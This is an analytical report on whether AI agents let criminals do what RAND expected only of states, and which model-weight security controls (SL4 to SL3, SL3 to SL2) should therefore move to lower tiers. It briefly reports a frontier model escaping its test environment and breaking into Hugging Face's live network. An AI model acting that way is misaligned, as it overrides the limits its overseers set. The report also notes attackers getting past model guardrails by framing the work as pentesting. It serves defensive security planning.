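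Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. This skill helps separate a lone professional (OC2) from a criminal syndicate (OC3), which RAND scores 2 and 4 on finding and exploiting zero-days. In July 2026 an open-weight model did not give a lone professional the syndicate's skill, at least against software as well defended as Chrome.

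That may not last. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would bring comparable open-weight models between January and April 2027. AISI has said such capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. AISI has also cautioned that the past lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps in capability that began with Mythos Preview.

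### Estimating the effect on crime

Test scores don't tell us how much more crime to expect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect the two. They built models of nine kinds of attack, by attackers ranging from low-skilled individuals to states, and drew on RAND's operational capacities to describe them. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as a product of four factors:

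*damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large one. Suppose AI brought in 50 percent more attackers, each made 50 percent more attempts, and the chance of success per attempt rose from 10 to 15 percent. Yearly damage would then be about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), even if each success did no more harm than before.

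Murray and colleagues first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They then estimated how the factors would change if AI reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates at larger scale, which one human expert checked for implausible values. Finally, the researchers repeatedly drew random values from the range of each estimate to produce a spread of possible outcomes.

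The AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve everything in both benchmarks. All four factors contributed. AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. This is evidence against tier compression as a general rule, although it could still happen for particular kinds of attack.

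The scheme also separates three types of uplift. AI can make an attack more likely to succeed, let attackers launch more attacks, or put larger and better-defended victims within reach. RAND's feasibility scores rate single operations, so they would not capture an increase in the number of attacks.

The experts disagreed most about the quantities, such as the number of attackers and the number of attempts. The language models often predicted much less uplift in these quantities than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates of current risk are also from 2025, before Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

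### Real attacks

In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it described as the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, treats it as the point where AI went from helping hackers to doing the hacking. The campaign is good evidence that AI can supply the labour for a large operation, but weaker evidence of what poorly resourced attackers can do with AI, since states usually run large espionage campaigns.

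The consultancy also describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models have therefore succeeded against live networks as well as simulated ones. But this was a frontier model that its developer was testing, not one that a criminal was using.

The best evidence on criminals concerns ARTEX, a free program released in the summer of 2026 for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Its agents use an AI model that the user connects to search for targets, try to break in and chain the steps together.

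On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, against organisations around the world since at least August (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI said ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once. Most of the attackers' copies that the FBI analysed used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models, which are fairly cheap and showed no observable guardrails when users presented the work as penetration testing. The developer took down the original in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

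The FBI also said that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to carry out complex operations against many targets (Greig 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). If so, amateurs can now do what RAND expected only of professionals. However, this is a general assessment, and some of the most striking cases involve groups that were not amateurs. The security company CrowdStrike attributed breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to Vapor Panda, a Chinese group that used ARTEX (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*).

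In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Some of the other figures need care. In a campaign involving a cloud backup service, several outlets reported that attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 customers, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that the figure counts attempts to sign in, not confirmed breaches. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

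Amazon found that attackers can use AI agents to steal the computing power the agents run on. In October and early November, its decoy systems, which record what attackers do, caught agents searching for login keys to commercial AI services. The attackers used the stolen keys to run more searches. RAND sorts attackers partly by budget, which is a weaker guide to what attackers can do when they steal their computing power. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on systems it did not monitor, according to IBTimes UK.

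The evidence from Britain is similar. The NCSC has recorded several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous tools of this kind to break into systems or disrupt services. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the attackers guessed weak passwords and abused exposed interfaces rather than using new vulnerabilities, and that the main change was speed. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, which covers the same NCSC notice, reports that the tools also make it cheap to keep attacking for a long time.

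In the real cases, AI has mostly let attackers launch more and faster attacks against targets that were already weak. None of the cases described involved an AI developer losing its model weights.

### What hacking skill doesn't buy

The main objection to drawing strong conclusions from this evidence is that stealing a well-guarded model takes more than hacking. Twelve of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access or human intelligence, such as bribery. A model that solves Zero Energy can't get anyone into a data centre or give a small group the contacts or nerve to recruit an employee. The objection is weaker for everyday crime. According to the NCSC's annual report, as covered in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of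 valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. AI tools can help with all four remotely.

Patience is a less clear advantage for states than it used to be. An AI agent can probe a target for weeks at little cost, so a small group no longer needs staff with the time to do it. But leading states also build up secret access over years or decades, and nothing in the tests or the criminal cases resembles that.

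The choice of victim matters too. A criminal who wants any weakly defended company can try thousands of them and move on when one resists. Someone who wants the weights of a particular model has to get past that developer's defences. Each extra attempt is another chance to find a mistake, but it also gives the developer's security team more to notice. ARTEX, for example, generates noisy traffic that may set off alerts. No test described here has measured whether a security team could respond within three hours.

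### Which boundaries have moved

The evidence is strongest at the bottom of RAND's scale and gets thinner toward the top.

| Boundary | Evidence that it has moved | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) to lone professional (OC2) | Free tools and cheap open-weight models automate whole attacks; the FBI reports use by people with little expertise | Moved, for attacks on weakly defended systems |
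| Lone professional (OC2) to criminal syndicate (OC3) | Small groups run several campaigns at once, but in July 2026 an open-weight model failed at the hardest exploit work | Moved for labour; not shown for advanced exploits |
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) to standard state operation (OC4) | Two frontier models broke into a hardened network, with safeguards off and nobody defending it | Not shown, but most likely to change as open-weight models catch up |
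| Standard (OC4) to top-priority state operation (OC5) | None | Not shown |

The judgement on the second boundary matters most for SL3, because a lone professional scores just one point below a syndicate on ten vectors. Where those vectors depend on labour or routine hacking skill, AI would only have to raise the lone professional's score by one point to move the matching defence down to SL2 under RAND's rule, even if the professional remained less capable than a syndicate overall.

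## Should attackers be defined by who they are or by what they can do?

Whether AI has moved a boundary between attacker classes depends on how the classes are defined. A definition can be based on the type of actor (such as "criminal" or "state"), on resources (people, time and money), or on demonstrated ability (which attack vectors an operation can carry out and how often it succeeds). These definitions used to give similar answers, because states had more people and money than criminals, and larger teams could do more. AI agents weaken the link between team size and ability by letting a small team do work that used to take a large one.

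A hypothetical group of ten experienced criminals spends several months and $1 million trying to steal a model's weights. It matches the team RAND uses to define OC3, the class for criminal syndicates. But its AI agents search for software flaws, write exploits and run intrusions in parallel, so in this work the group gets as much done as 100 specialists, the size of team that defines a standard state operation (OC4). It still has no government backing, no legal cover and no way to intercept phone calls. Nobody has publicly documented a group with exactly this mix of strengths. The closest examples are the small groups that used ARTEX to run several campaigns at once.

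### What a label misses

Sorting attackers by who they are would put a cybercrime syndicate in OC3 whether its AI agents were useless or highly capable. A developer that plans for "criminals" may therefore still be planning for what criminals could do in 2024.

Companies also use the labels loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies as of April 2026. Most of these describe people who might misuse a model rather than steal one. OpenAI mentions "professional hackers" and Microsoft a "low-skilled actor", and four developers describe no attacker. The AI coding company Magic comes closest to a measurable description, an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1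 million on computing. Zhang warns that two companies can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

Specialists who share information about attacks record an attacker's type separately from their skill. They use STIX, a format published by the standards body OASIS. One field gives the attacker's type, with about a dozen values such as criminal, hacker and terrorist. Another rates skill on seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. The section headed *Threat Actor Sophistication* also separates skill from resources, because a highly skilled attacker may have little money while an unskilled one may have the resources of an organised crime ring.

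Under STIX, the ten-person group's type would be criminal, but its skill is harder to rate. STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, from an older version of the standard, describes innovators as discovering most zero-days and new attack techniques, and as having deep knowledge of networks, operating systems and programming languages. If the agents find the zero-days, the group gets an innovator's results without necessarily having the knowledge. An analyst could therefore rate the group very differently depending on whether the rating includes the agents. Defenders need the rating that includes them, since a zero-day works equally well whoever found it.

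### What a count of people and money misses

A headcount limit also puts the group in OC3, which understates its capability. RAND anticipated this by treating its headcounts as a measure of capability, but a hurried reader will still compare only the number of people. Newer schemes also count people.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. He wants evaluators to write down which attacker they have in mind before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. The ten-person group might look like this:

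| Attribute | Range of tiers | The ten-person group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Basic prompting to redefining what is possible | Advanced: builds autonomous workflows with many steps |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None to intuitive mastery | Skilled: works and solves problems independently |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people, up to 100 or more | "Group": roughly four to twelve people |
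| Infrastructure | Publicly available to large-scale facilities | Dedicated: owns purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day to over six months | One to six months |

The group falls in the second-lowest of five tiers for organisational capacity. Zhang includes this attribute because a larger organisation can divide labour, keep going after failures and run several lines of work at once, which a lone attacker or small cluster can't do, however skilled. Agents now do some of this, but only the technical sophistication row reflects them, and there "Advanced" covers anyone who builds agent workflows, whether those workflows replace two people or ninety.

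The answer depends partly on what the definition is for. Zhang defines prior knowledge as what an attacker knows without AI, so that a test can measure how much a model adds. But a company that protects model weights needs to know what an attacker can do with AI. A scheme designed to measure uplift therefore can't be used to set security tiers without changes. Zhang also based the scheme's tiers on published research, such as the costs of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, and did not test whether the tiers predict which operations succeed.

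Money is a better guide than headcount to what attackers can do, because they can spend it on AI. Zhang cites work by AISI in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they had larger token budgets. But the same amount of money buys more work as models improve and prices fall, so an attacker limited to $1 million gets stronger each year.

RAND identifies another problem with estimating ability from cost. If a new exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, an attacker doesn't necessarily need that much money for each attack. States reuse such tools, so each further attack costs them far less. A criminal group that has already built and tested its agents has the same advantage on a smaller scale.

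A policy can rely heavily on these shortcuts. In a passage that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3. That is reasonable while people with few resources also have little ability. If cheap AI agents give these people a syndicate's hacking skills, they could also be able to steal the model's weights.

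### Rating each attack instead

Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products, scores how hard each attack is to carry out. Evaluators give points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that the attack takes, then add them up. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, give the range of points for four of the five factors:

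| Factor | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 point (under a week) | 19 points (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult access) |

An attack that takes several experts more than six months, using public information and unlimited access, scores 27 points before equipment is counted. If AI agents allowed a layman to do it in under a week, it would score 1. This example is extreme, but it shows that the method can register AI's effect without classifying the attacker as a criminal or a state. Evaluators would still have to agree on whether to count the agent as expertise, equipment or both.

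The version for smartcards scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. Work that takes more than four months scores 6 points for discovery but 10 for repetition. This distinction suits AI well, because a group could use expensive agents to find a flaw, then pass on a cheap program that exploits it.

The totals place attacks in five categories: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. FMV's *Scheme Note 22*, guidance from Sweden's defence materiel agency, describes one of the less demanding evaluations, in which evaluators check that a product resists attackers with Basic potential. They report the remaining weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but don't consider attacks that require at least Moderate potential. If AI turned one of those attacks into a Basic one, the product would be exposed to a weakness that the evaluators weren't required to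 look for.

Ratings of attackers' abilities have to be kept current. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, tells evaluators in *Scheme Note 22* (2020) to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days have passed between their assessment and the final report. The scoring rules also need updating. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* in August 2023 and a second version in February 2025.

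Rating attacks one at a time also neglects how attackers combine them. According to GlobalPlatform's slides, the method does not really consider attacks with several parts. RAND likewise acknowledges that its scores for single attack vectors leave out an attacker's ability to combine them creatively. The ten-person group may gain most from combining attacks, because agents can try many combinations of small flaws.

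Measuring the ability of real criminals is harder than testing a product. One way is to wait for them to attack and see what they can do. RAND's team did this in part by disregarding experts' claims that a class of attacker could not do something when several known cases showed that it could. Using known cases makes the scores less arbitrary, but the evidence comes only after the attacks, and many operations stay hidden for years. The other way is to test the AI models that criminals could use and estimate what a group could do with them. This gives results sooner but leaves out the defenders and the criminals' own skill.

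Expert ratings are quicker than either and less reliable. For their 2026 study of algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind AI progress), Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to judge, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack vector, then converted the combined answers into a five-point score. A company or standards body could repeat such an exercise often. But the experts' workshop took place in May 2025 and the report came out in July 2026. At AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI could complete would have doubled about three times in between.

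### Where a single ladder strains

Even an updated rating must be one of the five levels on RAND's scale. RAND chose a single cumulative scale because AI developers and policymakers want to match more capable models with higher levels of security, which is easiest if attackers also form a single ranking.

The ten-person group doesn't fit, because its agents strengthen it unevenly. RAND's own scores show where the difference between a syndicate and a state operation matters:

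| Attack vector | OC3 score | OC4 score | Effect of the group's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | Could bring the group close to OC4 |
| Social engineering | 5 | 5 | More attempts, but OC3 already has the top score |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | No clear change, and the classes score the same |
| Organisational leverage, such as investing to gain influence | 1 | 3 | Little help: the group still lacks a state's money and institutions |

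If a developer moves the whole group up to OC4, it will defend against investors and front organisations that these criminals don't have. If it leaves them in OC3, it will underestimate their supply of zero-days.

AI plausibly strengthens some attack skills more than others, but this is an inference. Researchers have measured AI's effect on software work far more than its effect on bribery or physical break-ins, so some of the apparent gap may only reflect what they have measured. RAND's experts also agreed more about digital attacks than about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. New scores would therefore be most reliable for the skills that AI seems to be changing fastest.

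Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered many non-technical routes to algorithmic insights highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An insight may be short enough to leak in a conversation, so an attacker doesn't need a syndicate to get it. A defender therefore learns almost nothing from ranking attackers on those routes. Ranking is more useful for hardware supply chains, which the experts thought amateurs and lone professionals would struggle to tamper with.

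The natural alternative is a profile that rates an attacker separately for each category of attack. The ten-person group might rate OC4 for running unauthorised code and OC3 for physical access. A single grade can also hide differences in how attackers would use AI. Zhang models two attackers, a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone for months and a group of five criminals who want quick money. Both could be graded "moderately capable", but the researcher would mainly want AI's help with planning, while the criminals would want it for information about their targets.

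IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, combines both approaches. Its four security levels describe attackers by their means, resources, skills and motivation. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 assumes the same means and skills but extended resources and high motivation. If the ten-person group attacked factories, an assessor could put it at level 3 or level 4, depending on whether its agents count as resources. The standards also let an operator set a separate level for each of seven areas of protection, such as user authentication and restricted data flow.

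### What a profile costs

The main drawback of defining attackers by what they can do is complexity. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 combinations of tiers, compared with RAND's five classes. Most combinations would never matter, but someone has to choose the ones that do. People also lose the ability to rank attackers. A syndicate with strong agents and a corporate spy with good contacts inside the company would each be ahead in one category, so neither would be stronger overall. A rule such as "this model needs protection against OC3" is easy to write and check, whereas a developer and its auditors could dispute each part of a rule with nine separate ratings.

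Profiles can also mislead if people average the scores in them. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. A group that can reach the weights entirely through software doesn't need to be good at bribery, so a low bribery score doesn't make it less of a threat.

An easier compromise is to keep the five classes and publish a rating for each attack category underneath. RAND already allows for something like this by telling readers to find the class that best fits the operation they fear and adjust their security where the operation differs. A developer defending against the ten-person group could plan for OC4 attacks on its software and OC3 attacks on its buildings, and still explain the choice in RAND's vocabulary. This helps only if someone updates the ratings, which would take more work than updating a single label.

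### The case for names

Names such as "organised criminals" are still used because a board member or legislator understands them immediately, while "an operation scoring 4 on zero-days at scale" needs a page of explanation. Names also carry information about motive. Two groups with identical skills can differ in whether they want a model's weights, and in whether they would sell them, publish them or keep them secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of AI developers, makes the related point that the most skilled and best-resourced attackers may gain less from AI and pay more attention to international norms, but could also do the most harm.

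One reply is that a definition can list motive separately, as IEC 62443's definitions do, without using it to rate an attacker's strength. Motive also depends on cost, so cheap AI agents could tempt people to try a theft they would not have tried before. A developer that has ruled out an attacker for lack of interest needs to recheck that judgement when attacks get cheaper.

Another reply is that names are less clear than they seem. According to *STIX v2.1*, OASIS has had to add a value for the private sector to STIX's list of attacker types. It also set up a committee to remove ambiguity from the ways different authors name and describe attackers, and to add context such as motive. Still, "state" conveys advantages that a skill rating would miss, including legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND writes these advantages into its definition of OC4, so the name is only shorthand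 for them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further in separating the attacker's strength from the decision about whom to defend against. Their framework estimates what security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight from an adversary of a given capability. The organisation decides which insights deserve protection and against whom, and it can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. The framework still holds if criminals become stronger, because a company can choose a higher class of adversary. But the framework uses RAND's 2024 classes, so each company has to work out which class today's criminals belong in.

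In RAND's classes, the title is only an example of who might belong, and the definition that follows it takes precedence. If the ten criminals and their agents are clearly more capable than ten professionals, they belong in OC4, not OC3, even though they are still a cybercrime syndicate. This keeps the classes consistent, but it means that a developer that meets SL3 has promised nothing about this group, although anyone who reads that SL3 can "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates" would reasonably think it had.

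## Which protections would have to move to lower tiers?

If criminals with AI agents can do some of what RAND expected only from states, some SL4 defences belong in SL3. Under RAND's assignment rule, a defence moves from SL4 to SL3 once AI raises a criminal syndicate's chance of success on the matching attack vector above 20 percent, which changes the syndicate's score for that vector from 1 to 2.

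Vectors with the same score can need very different amounts of help to reach a higher one. A syndicate with a 19 percent chance of success needs almost none, while one with a 1 percent chance needs a twentyfold improvement. Nevo and colleagues also define the score inconsistently, for an arbitrary attacker in the class in the note under their table and for the most capable one in the accompanying text. If the score describes the most capable syndicate, AI could make a hundred weaker gangs equally capable without changing the score.

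### The eight defences that start at SL4

Nine attack vectors score 1 for criminal syndicates (OC3). One of them, military takeover, also scores 1 for standard state operations (OC4). AI doesn't give criminals the military force needed for a takeover, so the defence against it stays in SL5. Defences against the other eight start at SL4. The verdicts below are this report's own inferences from RAND's rule, its descriptions of the attacks, and the evidence on AI. This report also inferred which SL4 measures match which vectors.

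| Attack vector | OC3 score | OC4 score | Could AI lift a syndicate above 1? | SL4 measure concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of physical access control systems | 1 | 3 | Plausibly | Stronger digital guarding, meticulous access logs |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | Plausibly, on thin evidence | Shielding against simple signal leaks, no devices near the weights |
| Model extraction | 1 | 2 | Plausibly; experts disagree widely | Output reconstruction, detection of adversarial outputs |
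| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | Plausibly | Advanced insider programme, integrity tests |
| Intentional backdoors | 1 | 2 | Unlikely | Source-code audits of hardware |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | Unlikely for now | Tighter limits on who can reach the machines |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | No | More guards |
| Organizational leverage attacks | 1 | 3 | No | Vetting of investors |

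The access control vector is the most likely to change, because cameras, alarms and digital locks run on software. RAND (2024) describes attacks on these systems as partly the same activity as running unauthorised code, but on different systems. Researchers at the security company F-Secure copied hotel master keys by exploiting a flaw in a digital lock system. Hacktivists got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras and, in some cases, the internal networks of the companies that used them. An AI agent that can find flaws in a web application could plausibly find them in a door system too.

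A break-in still requires a person on site, but RAND notes that where a site is easy to break into, capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk to themselves. Only the digital half of the SL4 measure against such break-ins would move to SL3, along with the access logs. The extra guards would stay in SL4 because they also protect against armed raids.

Side-channel attacks pick up information that equipment leaks through its sound, power use or radio signals. RAND describes researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. Others identified passwords by recording keystrokes through a phone's microphone, so an attacker could use malware on an employee's phone instead of a spy nearby. AI could help criminals interpret such noisy signals. Many experts think the leaks carry too little data to reveal a whole model, so a password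 or key is the more realistic target. They also disagreed about this type of attack more than most, which made its score uncertain even before considering AI.

In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's weights from its answers. The experts' views on how hard this is ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one component of the weights, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models. The main obstacle to recovering all the weights is making enough queries without being noticed.

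SL3 already limits how fast each account can query a model. RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, an attacker would probably need months to extract all the weights. Agents could spread the work over many accounts, and a hundred accounts would cut three months to less than a day. SL3 also includes monitoring for suspicious patterns across all users, so the SL4 measures would matter mainly if attackers learned to hide those patterns.

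Candidate placement means getting an attacker's own person hired. AI could write a convincing application, coach the candidate for interviews and do much of the job once they are hired. SL3 already includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to sensitive systems.

The remaining four depend on things that AI doesn't supply. Planting a backdoor in a widely used security product takes influence over standards or infrastructure, which RAND thinks only some states and large technology companies have. The CIA and German intelligence, for example, secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and weakened its cipher machines. Criminals can more easily slip malicious code into open-source projects, but RAND counts that as a different vector. RAND already gives syndicates a score of 4 and lone professionals a 2 on that vector, so the defence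 against it starts at SL2.

Attackers break into protected chips by freezing memory with liquid nitrogen or firing lasers at transistors, and they must have the device in their possession. AI might suggest what to try, but they would still need a laboratory. Armed entry depends even less on AI. Burglars at a Chicago data centre incapacitated a guard and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Gaining leverage over an organisation through investment still takes the money and institutions to make the investment look genuine.

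### Zero-days and the costliest measures

The rule handles the most expensive part of SL4 badly. Measures such as four independent security layers are largely a response to attackers with direct access to zero-days at scale. Criminal syndicates already score 2 on that vector, so the rule puts a defence against it in SL3. If their score rose to 4, that of a standard state operation, the result would be the same, because the rule depends only on whether a score is above 1.

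Such a rise would matter because, in RAND's comparison, monitoring software and a modest number of layers of defense can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker who has 50 can get past them.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that any one zero-day has a 5 percent chance of defeating a given layer of security, and that these chances are independent. The chance of getting through every layer would be:

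| Zero-days the attacker holds | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | 16.1% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 85.2% | 72.6% |

The 5 percent figure is made up, but the pattern holds for other small values. Moving from two layers to four helps most against an attacker with a moderate supply of flaws. Extra layers of ordinary software help much less against an attacker with a very large supply, so a developer also needs defences that still work when software fails.

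This is the reasoning behind SL4's other major measures. Nevo and colleagues no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points at that level, and want the most important protections built into hardware. If syndicates acquired zero-days in bulk, four measures would have strong claims to move to SL3:

- **Four independent layers** in place of two.
- **Hardware-enforced output limits.** RAND's strictest example of SL3's output-limited server releases 400 kilobytes an hour, so removing a terabyte would take about 285 years. An attacker who takes over the server's software might lift a limit set in software, but not one built into the hardware.
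- **Isolated weight storage**, which leaves fewer programs for an attacker to exploit on the way to the weights.
- **In-house discovery of zero-days.** RAND cites a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider discovering it. A developer that waits for vendors' updates could be exposed for all that time.

As far as public evidence shows, criminals don't yet have bulk access to usable software flaws. States can get it by law. China, for instance, requires people who find flaws to tell the government before they tell the company responsible. Criminals have to find flaws themselves or buy them at market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each. A syndicate with the $1 million budget RAND assumes could hold 50 only if each cost $20,000 or less, and at $20,000 it would have nothing left for the rest of the operation. The key question is whether AI lowers the cost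 of finding usable flaws that far. The open-weight model's failure on Chrome in July 2026 suggests that AI had not done so for well-defended software, although the best closed models did much better.

AI also makes in-house discovery cheaper for the defender. A frontier developer can search its own code with models that criminals can't yet download, so this measure, unlike the other three, may cost much less to move to a lower tier than it would have in 2024.

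### Movement from SL3 to SL2

The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for lone professionals (OC2) than for syndicates, so some SL3 defences may have to move down before any SL4 defences do. Those SL3 defences would be ones against the ten attack vectors on which syndicates score 2 and lone professionals score 1.

The clearest candidate is protection against alternative authentication, meaning neglected ways into a system that bypass the main login. Citrix, a software company, lost data after attackers guessed passwords through an old email interface. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left administration consoles open to the internet without a password. According to RAND, finding such openings takes systematic, meticulous work, but exploiting them is then fairly easy. An AI agent can do that kind of search for days at little cost.

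The matching SL3 measure requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass approval. Under RAND's rule, it would move to SL2 if a lone professional's chance of success passed 20 percent. Attacks through software flaws in access control systems are similar, as is model distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy on a model's answers. Distillation mostly takes many queries, so SL3's monitoring for such queries would move down too. AI helps less with wiretapping or reaching computers that have no network connection, since a lone professional might need someone on site for either.

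### What repeated attempts do to the odds

RAND's scores rate one operation at a time. Suppose that an attempt on some vector has a 2 percent chance of success, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 12 | 21.5% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

A developer facing a hundred attempts has an 86.7 percent risk that at least one succeeds, but the score depends on whether they belong to the same operation. If AI agents let one syndicate make all hundred within a single operation, that operation's score should rise from 1 to 5. If a hundred syndicates each try once, every operation still scores 1 and the rule leaves the defence in its current tier.

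Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. If only one developer in ten has the weakness an attack needs, and each attempt against such a developer works 20 percent of the time, the average chance per attempt is still 2 percent. But the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen developer succeeds is only about 10 percent, because nine developers in ten lack the weakness.

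Detection also limits how much an attacker gains from making more attempts. If each failed attempt had a 10 percent chance of alerting the security team, which then shut the attacker out for good, an attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed only about 17 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance of detection, that would rise to 67 percent. These figures understate the attacker's chances, since a syndicate that gets caught can return with new accounts and tools.

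Attack volume therefore strengthens the case for moving SL4's monitoring into SL3, even though no single score requires it. SL3 already includes automated detection of unusual activity. SL4 adds a comprehensive alert system over the monitoring logs and protects the logs in hardware, so an intruder can't erase the evidence of earlier attempts.

### RAND's 2026 list for SL3

RAND has since described the level in much more detail. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on August 25, sets out 262 security controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. RAND designed the controls for developers to put in place step by step over six to 12 months.

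The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 table, 29 vectors scored above 1 for OC3. The increase could be because RAND now thinks criminals or insiders can do more, or only because it divided the list differently. RAND's summary lists the attackers as organised cybercrime and insiders, and does not mention AI tools. A developer therefore can't assume that meeting all 262 controls would stop a syndicate with highly capable agents.

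A developer that started installing the controls on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. If the past lag holds, many developers would still be installing them when open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra arrive. However, RAND can revise a list this specific more easily than a general description, because it can add or tighten one control without rewriting the level.

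### Three ways to respond

In the earlier example, ten criminals use AI agents to do the hacking work of 100 specialists. A developer or standards body could respond by moving the group to a higher class, strengthening SL3, or adding controls only where the group has become stronger.

Under RAND's definitions, the group would move to OC4, and the developer would then need SL4 to stop it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* partly supports this move, arguing that AI systems may now rival some of the most sophisticated attackers in ability, while companies' security is broadly at SL3. The essay focuses mainly on what a thief could do with a stolen model, but an attacker who already has a comparable model would also be harder to keep out.

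The disadvantage is that SL4 requires investor vetting and integrity tests as well as defences against bulk zero-days. A developer might decide that it can't afford all of these and stay at SL3, which would leave its software as exposed as before.

Strengthening SL3 would preserve the plain meaning of its goal, to "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates". Policies that refer to the goal, as Google DeepMind's does, would not need rewriting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for data centre standards that can be updated. But a company that met the 2024 benchmark could keep advertising SL3 after the requirements changed. SL3 would need a date or version number, and policies would have to specify whether they mean the latest version. Every developer at SL3 would also pay for the changes, including those whose models a syndicate would have little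 reason to target.

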